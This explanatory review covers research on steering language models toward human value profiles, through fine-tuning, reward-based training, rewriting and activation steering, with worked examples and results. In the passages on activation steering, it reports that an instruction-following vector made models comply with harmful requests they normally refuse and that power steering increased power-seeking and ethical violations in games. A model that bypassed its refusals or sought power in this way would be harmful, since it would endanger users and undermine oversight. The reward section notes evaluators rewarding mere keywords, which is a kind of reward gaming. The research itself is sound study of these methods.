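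Training on both tasks cut the typical miss by more than half, to 0.9 points. That is still large for profiles like the sample one, where seven of the ten scores are within 0.8 points of each other. Answering 3 to every portrait would give an error of only 0.016 for the sample profile, and 0.064 for another published target with more extreme scores. The trained models' average error of 0.034 is between the two, so it does not show that they usually put the values in the right order, which a rank correlation would have tested directly.

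On both profiles, the prompted models did far worse than they would have by giving the same answer to every question. They were weak baselines, and their results are little evidence of how well a current model would follow the same prompt.

The survey also closely resembles the question-answering task. Both prompts have the same instructions, six options and layout, except that a portrait replaces the argument. A model that has learned to give ratings of about 4 for tradition in this format can do well by recognizing which portraits concern tradition. That takes some generalization, since the training arguments are quite unlike the portraits, but it doesn't require the model to express the profile in any other kind of text. Training on arguments alone barely lowered the survey error, from 0.189 to 0.182, but combining it with question answering lowered the error from 0.053 to 0.034. Fine-tuning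 on survey ratings, as Nie and colleagues do, raises the same doubt about whether the effect extends beyond the questionnaire.

To check ordinary writing, Kang and colleagues had people compare arguments for 40 randomly chosen target profiles, with two topics per profile. For each topic, three annotators read one argument by a trained model and one by LLaMA prompted with scores and definitions, then chose the one that better reflected the target profile. The annotators were graduate students who had studied Schwartz's theory. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.54, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

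The model trained on both tasks won most often against the prompted one. The two versions trained on a single task won about equally often, but the one trained only on arguments lost more often, even though this test asked for arguments. Kang and colleagues suggest that a choice between "would say" and "would not say" carries too little information about the profile. Another possible reason is that the model practices writing the rejected arguments in full, with only the word "not" in the opening phrase to mark them as rejected.

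Some of the judgments were difficult. Both the prompted model and the fully trained model agreed that assisted suicide should be a crime. The prompted model's reason was that killing someone is "not a good idea", while the fully trained model's was that "it is against the law to take another person's life". Kang and colleagues consider the second answer a clear expression of tradition, the sample group's highest value. But in Schwartz's refined theory, obeying the law belongs to conformity, which this group scores at 2.9. The training seems to have led the model to argue from a value close to tradition on the value circle, but not from tradition itself.

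The target profiles may have kept the reversed coding of the European Social Survey, in which a lower score means a value matters more. The sample group has benevolence in last place, tied with self-direction, although people in most countries rank benevolence near the top. The second published profile is stranger, with 5.0 for power, 1.5 for benevolence and 1.6 for universalism. Inverting the scores, as GESIS recommends for the survey's data, would give this group 2.0 for power, 5.5 for benevolence and 5.4 for universalism, which is an ordinary human profile. Reversed targets would not affect the two checks above, which only measure whether a model matches the profile it was given. They would matter for the tests in which Kang and colleagues used the models to predict people's behavior and opinions.

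### A second test with sharper profiles

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs*, applied the value injection method to Llama 2 7B with 154 new target profiles. They made 14 of these extreme, with a score of 6 for one value or one higher-order group and 1 for everything else. For each extreme profile, they added the ten most similar real profiles from the European Social Survey.

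The trained models' average error on the PVQ was 0.076, compared with 0.108 for a prompt that described each value and gave its target score. These errors correspond to typical misses of 1.4 and 1.6 points, so the advantage of training was about a quarter of a point. In the 2023 experiment, it was a full point over ChatGPT and more over LLaMA. Training may have done worse here because profiles with high peaks are harder to match, but that doesn't explain why prompting did better than in 2023. Much of the original gap probably arose because the earlier models were bad at following a prompt full of numbers.

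### Rewarding answers that come close to the target

The value injection method gives the model finished answers to imitate. BaseAlign, which Yao, Yi and colleagues introduced in *Value FULCRA* (2024), instead lets the model write its own answers and rewards those that come close to a target. The procedure repeats four steps:

1. The model answers a prompt.
2. A second model, the value evaluator, scores how the answer relates to each of Schwartz's ten values, on a scale from −1 to 1.
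3. The method compares these scores with the target and gives a higher reward the closer they are.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the model's weights to make highly rewarded answers more likely.

If $x^*$ is the list of target scores and $M(p,r)$ is the evaluator's list for answer $r$ to prompt $p$, training tries to minimize the average of

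$$\left|x^* - M(p,r)\right|$$

which is the sum of the differences over all the values. Suppose the target is 1 for benevolence, 1 for security and 0 for power. An answer that scores 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1 has a distance of 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.7. One that scores 0.5, 0.1 and 0.7 has a distance of 2.1, so it earns a lower reward.

BaseAlign's original version ignored any value on which an answer scored between −0.3 and 0.3. In the second answer above, this would remove security from the calculation and reduce the distance from 2.1 to 1.2. Leaving out weak scores makes sense because many questions have nothing to do with most values. Without this exception, an answer loses reward for every wanted value it doesn't mention, so training encourages the model to bring up security and benevolence even when they are irrelevant.

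BaseAlign applies its reward to free text, so it avoids the close match between training and test questions that complicates the 2023 survey result. But it depends heavily on the evaluator. If the evaluator scores the word "safety" as a commitment to security, the model can earn reward just by using the word.

The target profile may come from survey data, but BaseAlign uses one set by hand. It scores achievement, security, conformity, benevolence and universalism as 1 and the other five values as 0. This looks more like a description of a responsible assistant than a real person's survey results.

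### Deriving the target from people's choices

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, replaced the hand-set target with one calculated from human preferences. They started with pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which people had preferred one answer to the other. An evaluator scored both answers on each value. For each value separately, the method then looks for the target $x$ that is close to the preferred answers' scores $w$ and far from the rejected answers' scores $l$:

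$$x^* = \arg\min_x \sum \left(|x - w| - |x - l|\right)$$

The sum over all the pairs always reaches its minimum at one of the observed scores, so the method only has to try those scores. In an example with two pairs and a single value, security, the preferred answers score 0.8 and 0.6, and the rejected ones score 0.2 and −0.4.

| Candidate target | Distance to preferred answers | Distance to rejected answers | Difference |
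|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.4 | −1.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.8 | −1.6 |

The method sets the target to 0.8, although the preferred answers average only 0.7. It gives distance from the rejected answers as much weight as closeness to the preferred ones, so the target tends to go to an extreme when people consistently favor answers that score higher on a value. The result shows which direction people prefer but does not reliably show how much of the value they want.

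The actual targets follow this pattern. After about 16,000 pairs, five of Schwartz's values had a target of exactly 1 and the other five were between −0.1 and 0.1. Ye and colleagues describe the result as a close match to the hand-set target, and the two agree to within 0.1 on eight values. On the other two, achievement fell from 1 to 0 and hedonism rose from 0 to 1. The new target therefore sets hedonism as high as conformity, although these values tend to conflict in people. Because the target is distilled from many people's choices, it need not resemble any one person's profile.

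Ye and colleagues scored the trained models' answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, with higher scores better on both. With Schwartz's values, harmlessness improved from −1.52 under the original method to −1.40, while helpfulness fell from 2.15 to 2.13. They had also switched to a different evaluator, stopped training earlier and removed the exception for weak scores, so the new target may not have caused the improvement. Their own set of five values, derived from text written by language models, was social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. It did slightly better than Schwartz's, scoring −1.26 for harmlessness and 2.16 for helpfulness.

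Neither measure shows whether a model reached its target profile. A model could become more helpful and less harmful while missing the target on several values, so these results are stronger evidence that BaseAlign improves an assistant than that it reproduces a chosen profile. Ye and colleagues also point out that the algorithm assumes one target for everyone, and they would like future methods to accommodate different people.

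### One model for many profiles

The value injection method requires training a new adapter for each profile to serve different people. Poole and Jahanbakhsh reduce the number of adapters by using DPO to train one per value instead. Another option is to train a single model that takes the target profile as input along with the question.

Guo, Yao and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Value Alignment of Large Language Models*. Their targets give each value a priority from 1 to 5, and they want a model's answers to match both the scores and their order. Suppose the target is 5 for security and 3 for achievement. An answer that scores 4 and 2 and one that scores 4 and 4 both miss each value by one point, but only the first keeps security above achievement.

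The COUPLE method has a strong language model rewrite answers until they fit the target value profile. The model first picks out the ideas in an answer that reveal its values and uses them to score all the values together. If the scores are too far from the target, the model works out which ideas would follow from the target profile and writes a new answer around them. It also receives information about which values are compatible or opposed and how important each is relative to the others. The rewriting is meant to change only what depends on the values and to preserve features such as tone.

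In one example, the original answer defends school uniforms because they preserve tradition and discipline, and it scores 5 for tradition and 1 for self-direction. The target profile includes 5 for self-direction and 4 for hedonism, so the new answer argues that students should choose their own clothes. It mentions comfort as a bonus but focuses on the freedom to explore one's identity, which keeps self-direction ahead of hedonism. The value injection method's threshold would treat scores of 4 and 5 alike.

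A strong model can use COUPLE when it answers, without any training. For smaller models, the rewritten answers become data for supervised fine-tuning. Each example combines a target profile, a question and an answer that fits both, and a variant also includes the reasoning steps. Because the profile is part of the input, one model can learn to serve many profiles. The strong model can also write examples for profiles that are rare in existing data. Guo and colleagues see this scarcity as the main weakness of earlier trained methods. The 2023 experiment gives their view some support, because errors were sometimes high for small clusters. To explain those errors, Kang and colleagues instead suggest that one unusual member has more influence on the average of a small group.

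Guo and colleagues report that COUPLE outperformed the methods they compared it with on two datasets, each with a different value system. However, the quality of its training data is limited by the strong model's judgments, because that model both scores the original answers and writes the replacements. Guo and colleagues reduce the risk of poor judgments by adjusting the scoring criteria so that the model's scores agree better with a small set of human ratings.

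*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) recommends continued pretraining, which needs much more compute. The model resumes the kind of training that first produced it, learning to predict the next piece of text, but from documents selected for their values. The procedure places each document in a space of Schwartz's values, keeps those within a set distance of the target and reduces the share of those that reinforce the unwanted orientation. The paper reserves this step for values that methods needing less compute have failed to change.

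Once training has built a single profile into the weights, changing it requires more training or another adapter. That matters little for simulating a fixed survey group, but it is awkward for an assistant with many users. Liscio and colleagues raise this objection to fine-tuning and turn instead to methods that steer a model while it answers.

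## How can values be steered through a model's internal activations?

Activation steering adds a steering vector to a model's activations while the model writes, so unlike prompting, it requires access to the model's internals. The method relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model represents a concept, such as the value of security, roughly as a direction in its activation space. Moving the activations in that direction should make the model express more of that value.

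### How to build a steering vector

The simplest recipe subtracts one average from another, as Liscio and colleagues do. Researchers collect answers that express the value and answers that do not, then record the activations for each answer at one layer. The layer produces a list of numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word), so they first average these into one list per answer. If $E$ is the set of answers that express the value, $U$ is the set of those that do not, and $\bar a(r)$ is the averaged list for answer $r$, then the steering vector is

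$$v = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{r\in E}\bar a(r) - \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{r\in U}\bar a(r)$$

While the model writes a new answer, they add $\alpha v$ to the activations at that layer, where $\alpha$ is again the steering strength.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers per token. Suppose a model had only two, and six answers produced these activations:

| Answers | Activations | Average |
|---|---|---|
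| Express security | (3, 1), (4, 2), (5, 3) | (4, 2) |
| Do not express security | (0, 3), (1, 1), (2, 2) | (1, 2) |

The steering vector is (4, 2) − (1, 2) = (3, 0). Its second number is 0 because both sets have the same average for that number. If the model's activation is (1, 3) during a new answer, adding the vector at a strength of 1 moves it to (4, 3), close to the answers that express security. A strength of 4 moves it to (13, 3), far from all six examples.

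A vector captures every consistent difference between the two sets, including accidental ones. Suppose the second number is higher for texts about computers, and most of the security examples happen to be about online safety. The averages might then be (4, 5) and (1, 2), giving a vector of (3, 3). Steering toward security would push the model just as strongly toward writing about computers.

### ConVA: matched examples and the smallest sufficient push

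Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, ran into this problem when they had GPT-4o write texts for and against security. Their lists of the 25 most frequent words in each set had only three words in common. Words such as "digital" and "financial" were frequent only in the supporting texts.

Their method, ConVA, uses matched pairs. GPT-4o writes 100 texts that express a value, then rewrites each to oppose that value while keeping the scenario and sentence structure. In one pair, a school principal introduces an anti-bullying program so that students feel safe. In the opposing version, she decides against it so that students learn to handle conflicts themselves. With these pairs, the lists for security had 17 words in common.

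ConVA does not subtract averages. It trains a linear classifier to distinguish the two sets of activations. The classifier estimates the probability that an activation $h$ comes from a text that expresses the value:

$$P(h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Training sets the weights $w$ and the number $b$. The steering vector is $w$ rescaled to length 1, and it points in the direction in which the probability rises fastest.

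To decide when to steer, ConVA first uses a separate model, called the gate, to score how relevant the user's question is to the value. If the score is too low, the model answers without steering. Otherwise, ConVA steers each activation whose probability $P(h)$ is below a chosen target $P_0$, using the smallest push that reaches the target:

$$\epsilon = \frac{\ln\frac{P_0}{1-P_0} - w\cdot h - b}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

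In the two-number example, a classifier with $w = (2, 0)$ and $b = -5$ puts the boundary halfway between the two original averages. The activation (1, 3) has a probability of about 0.05. Raising it to the target of 0.95 takes a push of (2.94 + 3) / 2 = 2.97, which moves the activation to (3.97, 3). An activation of (2.5, 3) needs a push of only 1.47, and one of (4, 2) needs none because its probability is already just above 0.95. The basic recipe would push all three by the same amount.

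ConVA applies this to every layer where the classifier is more than 90% accurate, except the last five, where steering tends to make the text less fluent. Finding a vector takes less than about 20 minutes on one consumer graphics card, but Jin and colleagues still had to tune both thresholds separately for each value. For Llama 2 7B, the gate's threshold ranged from 0.007 for hedonism to 0.6 for achievement. The target $P_0$ is a level of confidence that the value is present at all, so it can't be used directly to set tradition to, say, 4.2 on a six-point scale.

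Jin and colleagues tested each value on 100 dilemmas, such as whether to put performance at work ahead of health. GPT-4o judged whether each answer favored the target value. On Llama 2 7B, ConVA had the highest success rates, with an average relative improvement of 29.6% across the ten values. For every value, at least 97% of its answers were fluent. ConVA and the other methods were all less successful for power. On newer models with up to 72 billion parameters, the reported average gains over the strongest alternative ranged from 13.8% to 41.2%.

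Three people also rated a sample of 100 answers from each of three methods. The ranges below show the lowest and highest of the three raters' results.

| Method | Answers that favored the value | Fluent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Value prompt | 30–43% | 99–100% |
| Averaged vector with a fixed strength | 47–52% | 85–86% |
| ConVA | 79–87% | 99–100% |

The value prompt was a fairly weak baseline. It told the model that it had "a high level of" the value and defined the value, but did not tell it to choose a side. In a published example about celebrating traditional holidays, the prompted model recommended a balance between tradition and modern celebrations, which does not count as a success. A more direct prompt might have narrowed the gap.

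ConVA can also override a prompt. When Jin and colleagues told the model to play someone who violates the target value, ConVA's success rate was about as high as without that instruction. A prompt that supported the value raised the success rate slightly, so prompting and ConVA may work well together.

Steering can lower a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 academic subjects. Jin and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B on four subjects unrelated to the values, including astronomy. It scored 0.476 without steering, 0.455 with ConVA and 0.272 with ConVA after they removed the gate. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 0.25. The gate prevents most of the drop by turning steering off, which doesn't help when a question involves both values and facts. For example, someone deciding whether to have an operation may need accurate medical information in an answer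 that the gate has selected for steering.

### Steering toward several values

ConVA steers toward one value at a time. Jin and colleagues tried methods for combining several values but found it hard to make the text follow specific weights. Poole and Jahanbakhsh add together the vectors for the values they select from a person's profile.

Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *VISPA*, avoid combining vectors by generating a separate comment for each value. A classifier scores how relevant 31 values are to the user's question and keeps the top six. Ten of the 31 are Schwartz's, and the rest include cultural dimensions, moral theories and safety concerns such as truthfulness. For a question about destroying an oil rig to save 100 babies from cancer, the classifier selected benevolence, justice, virtue ethics, harmfulness, utilitarianism and achievement. For each selected value, a Llama model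 steered toward that value writes a comment on the question. A second model uses the comments to write the final answer.

The second model receives the steered comments in its prompt and needs no steering itself, so VISPA can use ChatGPT for the final answer even though researchers can't access its activations. Depending on the task, that answer can summarize several perspectives, reflect one requested value or estimate how opinions are distributed in a population.

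On a benchmark of health questions, VISPA covered more of the relevant values than the competing methods for five of the seven models that wrote final answers. For example, ChatGPT's coverage rose from 26.7% to 39.1%. For the other two, both Qwen2.5 models, prompting with different personas did better.

Reflecting one requested value is closer to giving a model a chosen profile, but VISPA's results on this task were less favorable. In the part of the benchmark based on the Value Kaleidoscope dataset, prompting the unmodified model beat VISPA by 8 to 15 points for the three newest of the seven models, Llama 3 8B and both Qwen2.5 models. VISPA helped the two Llama 2 models most. They had done badly without it, so steered comments may be most useful to models that can't follow a value prompt well.

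Zheng and colleagues tested the selection step by replacing the six chosen values with a fixed set of Schwartz's ten. Selection improved the match with human opinion distributions for all six models tested. Its effect on coverage ranged from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 2.4, with an average gain of about 0.3. Selection also drew on 21 values that the fixed set lacked, so the better match may partly come from the larger pool.

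The quality of the comments depended on how the researchers calculated the vector and its strength. With averaged vectors and fixed strengths, 11.9% of the output was gibberish, compared with 6.8% and 0.7% for two alternatives, though the 0.7% version had the most repetition, at 17.3%. Among Schwartz's values, the gibberish rate ranged from 2.6% for hedonism to 10.6% for universalism.

### Vectors from unprompted and prompted answers

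GPT-4o wrote the examples used to compute ConVA's vectors. Researchers can also compute vectors from the steered model's own answers, with or without a value prompt. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues compared the vectors from prompted and unprompted answers, mainly in Qwen2.5-7B.

The researchers had the model answer 26,334 opening questions from real conversations under two conditions. In one, the model had no system prompt (the instructions a model receives before the conversation). In the other, a system prompt defined a value and told the model to prioritize it. GPT-4o-mini marked which answers expressed the value. The researchers then applied the averaging recipe to each condition separately, which produced an intrinsic vector from the unprompted answers and a prompted vector from the prompted ones.

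For any given value, the two vectors point in partly the same direction. To isolate the separate part of one vector, Han and colleagues subtract its projection onto the other:

$$v_{\text{separate}} = v - \frac{v\cdot u}{u\cdot u}\,u$$

If the intrinsic vector $u$ were (3, 0) and the prompted vector $v$ were (4, 3), the overlap would be (4, 0) and the separate part (0, 3). Removing the overlap would shorten the prompted vector from 5 to 3, a loss of 40%. The actual prompted vectors lost between 32% and 73% of their length.

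The table shows the increase in the target value from steering with each vector, averaged over the ten values. In one test, the model rated PVQ portraits on the usual six-point scale. In the other, it answered the items in its own words, and GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 10. The researchers gave both tests in English, Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean.

| Vector | Ratings, English | Ratings, all five languages | Written answers, English | Written answers, all five languages |
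|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.86 | +1.74 | +1.03 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.44 | +2.21 | +1.12 | +1.04 |
| Intrinsic, separate part | +0.23 | +0.47 | +0.57 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, separate part | +1.31 | +1.62 | +0.52 | +0.52 |

The prompted vector had a stronger effect on ratings and kept more than half of that effect after the overlap was subtracted, while the intrinsic vector kept much less. Subtracting the overlap shortens both vectors by the same proportion, which depends only on the angle between them, so the prompted vector must contain something extra that affects ratings. In written answers, the two vectors had nearly equal effects, with or without the overlap. These effects were also smaller relative to the scale. An increase of 1.12 in written answers is about a ninth of the range from 0 to 10, while an increase of 2.44 in ratings is about half the range from 1 to 6.

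The vectors came from English conversations but worked in all five languages, which suggests that they represent more than English vocabulary. The prompted vector raised ratings by 2.71 in Spanish, more than in English, and by 1.49 in Chinese, where it had the least effect.

Han and colleagues also wrote dilemmas in which two values conflict. According to GPT-4o-mini's judgments, steering with either vector made answers favor the target value more, and the prompted vector was slightly more effective. The effects were moderately weaker in translated dilemmas. In text-based games, steering toward power increased power-seeking and ethical violations, while steering toward benevolence reduced both.

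The part that the two vectors share seems to encode much of the value's meaning. When the researchers amplified individual neurons that contribute to both vectors, the model expressed the value more, often by a larger margin than when they amplified neurons specific to one. The arrangement of the shared directions also resembles Schwartz's four higher-order groups, although *Steering Geometry* (2026) examines whether such a result depends on how the vectors are extracted.

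To find out what prompting adds, Han and colleagues subtracted each intrinsic vector from the prompted vector for the same value. The ten differences pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.476 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). This suggests that prompting affects more than the named value, and the researchers interpret the common direction as a general tendency to follow instructions. Steering with it made models better at following instructions unrelated to values, about grammatical gender in translations. It also made them much more likely to comply with harmful requests that they would normally refuse.

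Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *VIAS*, found a similar problem with 21 workplace values, such as innovation and confidentiality. They first contrasted answers that followed all the values relevant to a scenario with answers that violated them. The resulting vectors for different values were almost interchangeable, with cosine similarities of 0.91 to 0.94. The researchers then contrasted answers to a prompt that listed every relevant value with answers to a prompt that omitted one. This reduced the similarities to between 0.09 and 0.45 but did not give independent control over each value.

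The steering vectors worked best alongside a prompt. Mistral 7B's answers complied with every relevant value in 63.9% of scenarios with neither steering nor a value prompt, 66.1% with steering alone, 72.1% with the prompt alone and 75.2% with both. Steering used a single combined vector for all 21 values, so much of the gain could come from a stronger general tendency to comply.

### Steerability and varied wording

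Prompted vectors also make a model's wording slightly more uniform. One measure Han and colleagues used was the share of distinct two-word sequences in the steered answers, which was 0.362 with intrinsic vectors and 0.342 with prompted ones. The gap was much wider with only the vectors' separate parts, which gave shares of 0.402 and 0.203. When steered toward achievement, the model often used words such as "work" and "project" with the intrinsic vector, but favored "achievement", "growth" and "goals" with the prompted one.

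The researchers also found that value prompts alone, without steering, made answers less varied. Prompted vectors probably have the same effect because they are built from such answers. The neurons specific to each vector fit this explanation. For achievement, neurons specific to the intrinsic vector respond to descriptions of effort and setbacks, even when the text never mentions achievement. For security, neurons specific to the prompted vector tend to respond to obvious keywords such as "threat".

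Choosing between the complete vectors involves only a small trade-off in practice. The difference in variety is statistically significant on most measures, but both vectors score 0.298 for two-word sequences after adjusting for length. In written answers, the prompted vector's advantage averages just 0.06 points across the five languages. The prompted vector is clearly stronger for simulating questionnaire responses. For advice or conversation, the intrinsic vector is slightly weaker but less likely to keep repeating the name of the value.

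### Why researchers cap the strength

Han and colleagues tried strengths from 1 to 10. PVQ scores rose with strength but MMLU scores fell, so they chose the highest strength that lowered MMLU by less than five points. For Qwen2.5-7B, this was 4. The results in the table all use strengths chosen this way, and a higher strength would probably have raised PVQ scores further but made the model less capable. Steering worked best in the model's middle layers.

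*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) explains this compromise with a simplified mathematical model of how steering changes the probability of each possible next token. As the strength increases, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls. Tokens unrelated to the target concept peak earlier, so at moderate strengths their probability is already falling while that of related tokens is still rising. At very high strengths, almost all the probability goes to a few tokens. Experiments on eleven language models supported these predictions.

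The loss of ability varies widely between studies. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering 11 models at moderate strengths lowered their MMLU scores by at most 2.25 points. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one method lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score by 16 points when steering toward honesty, but mostly preserved the model's abilities when steering toward compassion. The method used a boundary between honest and dishonest activations, and neutral text fell on the dishonest side, so the method steered it unnecessarily. ConVA's classifier could also misclassify neutral text, which is another reason ConVA needs a gate.

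Even a carefully chosen cap does not suit every question. In Taimeskhanov and colleagues' analysis, the steering strength at which a token's probability peaks depends on the preceding text. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cites experiments in which some inputs responded strongly to a vector while others did not respond or moved in the opposite direction. Steering can therefore raise the average PVQ score by two points and still weaken the value in some answers.

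## Which method comes closest to one person's value profile?

Poole and Jahanbakhsh compared prompting, activation steering and DPO on the same real people's profiles. DPO adapters combined with a prompt about the relevant values came closest. On average, the values in the advice had a rank correlation of 0.52 with the person's priorities, compared with 0.13 for a model given no information about the person. These figures come from a model judge. Human readers rated the values in only one steered condition, where they noticed a much smaller change than the judge did.

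### Real profiles and difficult choices

Poole and Jahanbakhsh chose 152 test profiles from their nationally representative sample of 959 people. They grouped the sample by highest value and picked eight people from each of the 19 groups, repeatedly adding the person least like those already chosen. They made sure to include both people with a few dominant values and people with nearly flat profiles. These profiles vary much more than a random sample would, so the results show how well each method handles unusual priorities, not how well it would serve a typical user.

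A language model wrote the scenarios, which are first-person requests for advice. In each one, two values from different higher-order groups conflict. For example, someone has won a fully funded six-month residency to produce a series about street vendors, but coordinates medication deliveries for three older neighbors and helps care for a sister's newborn twins. Other models checked that people could reasonably defend either choice. The 1,501 scenarios cover 132 pairs of values, with about a dozen for most pairs. The researchers used most of the scenarios for training and tuning and kept 132 for the final test. Each personalized method answered all 132 for all 152 profiles, or 20,064 answers per method.

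To find out whether such conflicts occur in practice, Poole and Jahanbakhsh ran a classifier on 10,000 opening requests from real chatbot conversations. It identified 92 requests for personal advice, less than 1% of the total, and a quarter of those (23) involved a conflict between values.

### Choosing two values for each question

Most of a person's 19 values have little to do with any particular question. For each question, a language model gives every value $v$ a relevance score $r_v$ of 0, 0.5 or 1. The system multiplies this by the person's centered score for the value, $u_v$:

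$$s_v = u_v \times r_v$$

It then steers toward the two values with the highest products. Suppose a user, Clara, asks whether to spend her savings on a year of sailing. Her mother would miss her, and Clara would have no money left for emergencies.

| Value | Clara's centered score | Relevance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance | +1.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Caring | +1.2 | 0.5 | +0.6 |
| Self-direction of action | +1.1 | 1 | +1.1 |
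| Hedonism | +0.6 | 0.5 | +0.3 |
| Stimulation | +0.4 | 1 | +0.4 |
| Personal security | −0.7 | 1 | −0.7 |

The targets are self-direction of action and caring. Tolerance is Clara's highest value, but it is not a target because it has no bearing on the question. Caring is only partly relevant, but it ranks above stimulation because it matters much more to her. The two targets conflict here, since self-direction is a reason to go and caring is a reason to stay. The formula does not resolve this conflict, but the prompt requires the model to recommend one option clearly.

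As written, the formula gives an irrelevant value a product of 0, which is higher than the product for any relevant value on which the person scores below average. As a result, if a question mainly raises values that the person cares little about, the system could steer toward values unrelated to the question.

All three methods use the same two targets:

- The prompt names and defines them. It also lists up to two relevant values that the person scores below average, such as personal security for Clara, and tells the model to give them lower priority.
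- Activation steering adds the two targets' vectors in the model's middle and later layers.
- DPO combines the LoRA adapters for the two targets.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh limited the targets to two because adding more vectors weakened the effect of each one and made the text less coherent.

### How the methods compared

GPT-4o-mini rated from 1 to 6 how strongly each answer expressed each value. The rank correlation uses only the values relevant to the scenario. A second judge, GPT-4o, rated from 1 to 5 how well the reasoning supported the recommendation. The researchers ran the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B and repeated them on Qwen3 8B. They could test only prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite because they had no access to its internals.

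| Method | Rank correlation, Llama | Rank correlation, Qwen | Rank correlation, Gemini | Reasoning, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personalization | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 4.00 |
| Demographics in the prompt | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 3.95 |
| Full profile in the prompt | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 3.64 |
| Relevant values in the prompt | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 3.81 |
| Activation steering alone | 0.34 | 0.34 | – | 3.46 |
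| Activation steering and relevant values | 0.48 | 0.54 | – | 3.16 |
| DPO adapters alone | 0.38 | 0.25 | – | 3.70 |
| DPO adapters and relevant values | 0.52 | 0.59 | – | 3.41 |

Without personalization, the model gives everyone the same kind of advice, so its small positive correlation comes from default priorities that many people happen to share. Adding a person's age, gender, ethnicity and political affiliation made almost no difference on any of the three models and worked less well than providing the profile itself.

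Two rankings with a correlation of about 0.5 can still differ considerably. Clara ranks the five relevant values in the order caring, self-direction, hedonism, stimulation and personal security. An answer that ranked them self-direction, stimulation, caring, hedonism and personal security would score exactly 0.5. It keeps security last, but caring drops from first to third.

The other measures also improved but did not come close to a perfect match. With DPO adapters and the prompt, Jensen–Shannon divergence fell from 0.176 to 0.126, where 0 would mean that the answer's emphasis across values matched the person's exactly. Poole and Jahanbakhsh also measured how often the value an answer expressed most strongly was the person's highest relevant value. This score, which runs from 0 (never) to 1 (always) and gives partial credit for ties, rose from 0.22 to 0.41.

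The ranking of the methods depends partly on the model. Activation steering added 0.11 to the prompt's correlation on Llama but almost nothing on Qwen, where it also lowered the reasoning score from 3.49 to 2.74. The researchers had tuned the steering less carefully for Qwen, which may explain some of this. DPO adapters alone matched the prompt on Llama but did much worse than it on Qwen. Using only the relevant values worked better than using the full profile on all three models. Adding DPO adapters to the relevant values gave the best match on both open models, the only ones where the researchers could test this combination.

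The better match came with weaker reasoning. On Llama, the reasoning score fell by 0.59 points with DPO adapters and the prompt, and by 0.83 with activation steering and the prompt. In the published answers to the residency question, both methods recommend the residency to a person who puts achievement and self-direction first. The DPO answer makes a fairly clear case for it, but the activation-steered answer contradicts itself by warning that "staying with the residency might mean passing on the chance" to create something with impact.

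Human ratings of logical quality fell less with personalization than the judge's did. The average from 52 people who rated a sample of answers fell from 4.10 without personalization to 3.88 with DPO adapters and the prompt, while the judge's average for the same conditions fell from 3.97 to 3.41. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that the judge partly penalizes self-interested advice even when the argument is sound. The human study did not include activation steering, which had the lowest scores.

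### How much does selecting the values help?

Using only the relevant values, rather than the full profile of 19, raised the correlation on Llama by 0.08. Most of that gain seems to depend on telling the model which values are lower priority. In a smaller test, removing that part of the prompt left only the two most important relevant values and lowered the correlation from 0.363 to 0.295, about the same as with the full profile (0.292).

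The full-profile prompt also labels some values as low priority, but it mixes relevant and irrelevant values and has no explicit instruction to put one group above the other. Poole and Jahanbakhsh did not test a full profile with that instruction added, so their results show that combining selection and contrast works better than the full-profile prompt, but not how much selection contributes by itself.

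They cite *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that irrelevant preferences can dilute steering. The study tested how well models choose between two answers for a user, a task also used in training chatbots on preferences. The best models chose correctly less than 75% of the time when given a full profile of about 200 statements about values and four about writing style, compared with more than 99% when given only the relevant preferences.

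That difference probably overstates the benefit. Ghate and colleagues kept only conversations for which GPT-4.1 always chose correctly when shown just the relevant preferences, so a nearly perfect score in that condition was expected. Finding the right statement among 200 is also harder than finding the right score among 19. The result supports selection more strongly for long profiles, such as those an assistant might build over years of conversations, than for a single questionnaire.

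### What human readers noticed

To check the model judge, Poole and Jahanbakhsh used ratings from their 51 human readers. Each person read five answers without personalization and five from the prompt with relevant values, and rated three relevant and three irrelevant values in each answer. Their ratings of the targeted values were only 0.19 points higher with the prompt.

The prompt therefore shifted the intended values in the right direction without making the whole answer sound more value-laden, but most readers would hardly notice such a small difference on a six-point scale. The targeted values already had fairly high ratings without personalization, because advice about a scenario involving caring and independence tends to mention both. A small change in emphasis can still reorder values that are nearly tied, which helps explain how the rank correlation could almost triple, from 0.13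 to 0.37, when the ratings changed so little.

Across all the ratings, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.48 with the human scores, so they account for only about a quarter of the variation in the human scores. This correlation may overstate how well the judge ranks the values relevant to a scenario, which is what the main results require. Half of the values in the check were irrelevant to the scenario, and telling relevant values from irrelevant ones is easier than ranking the relevant ones.

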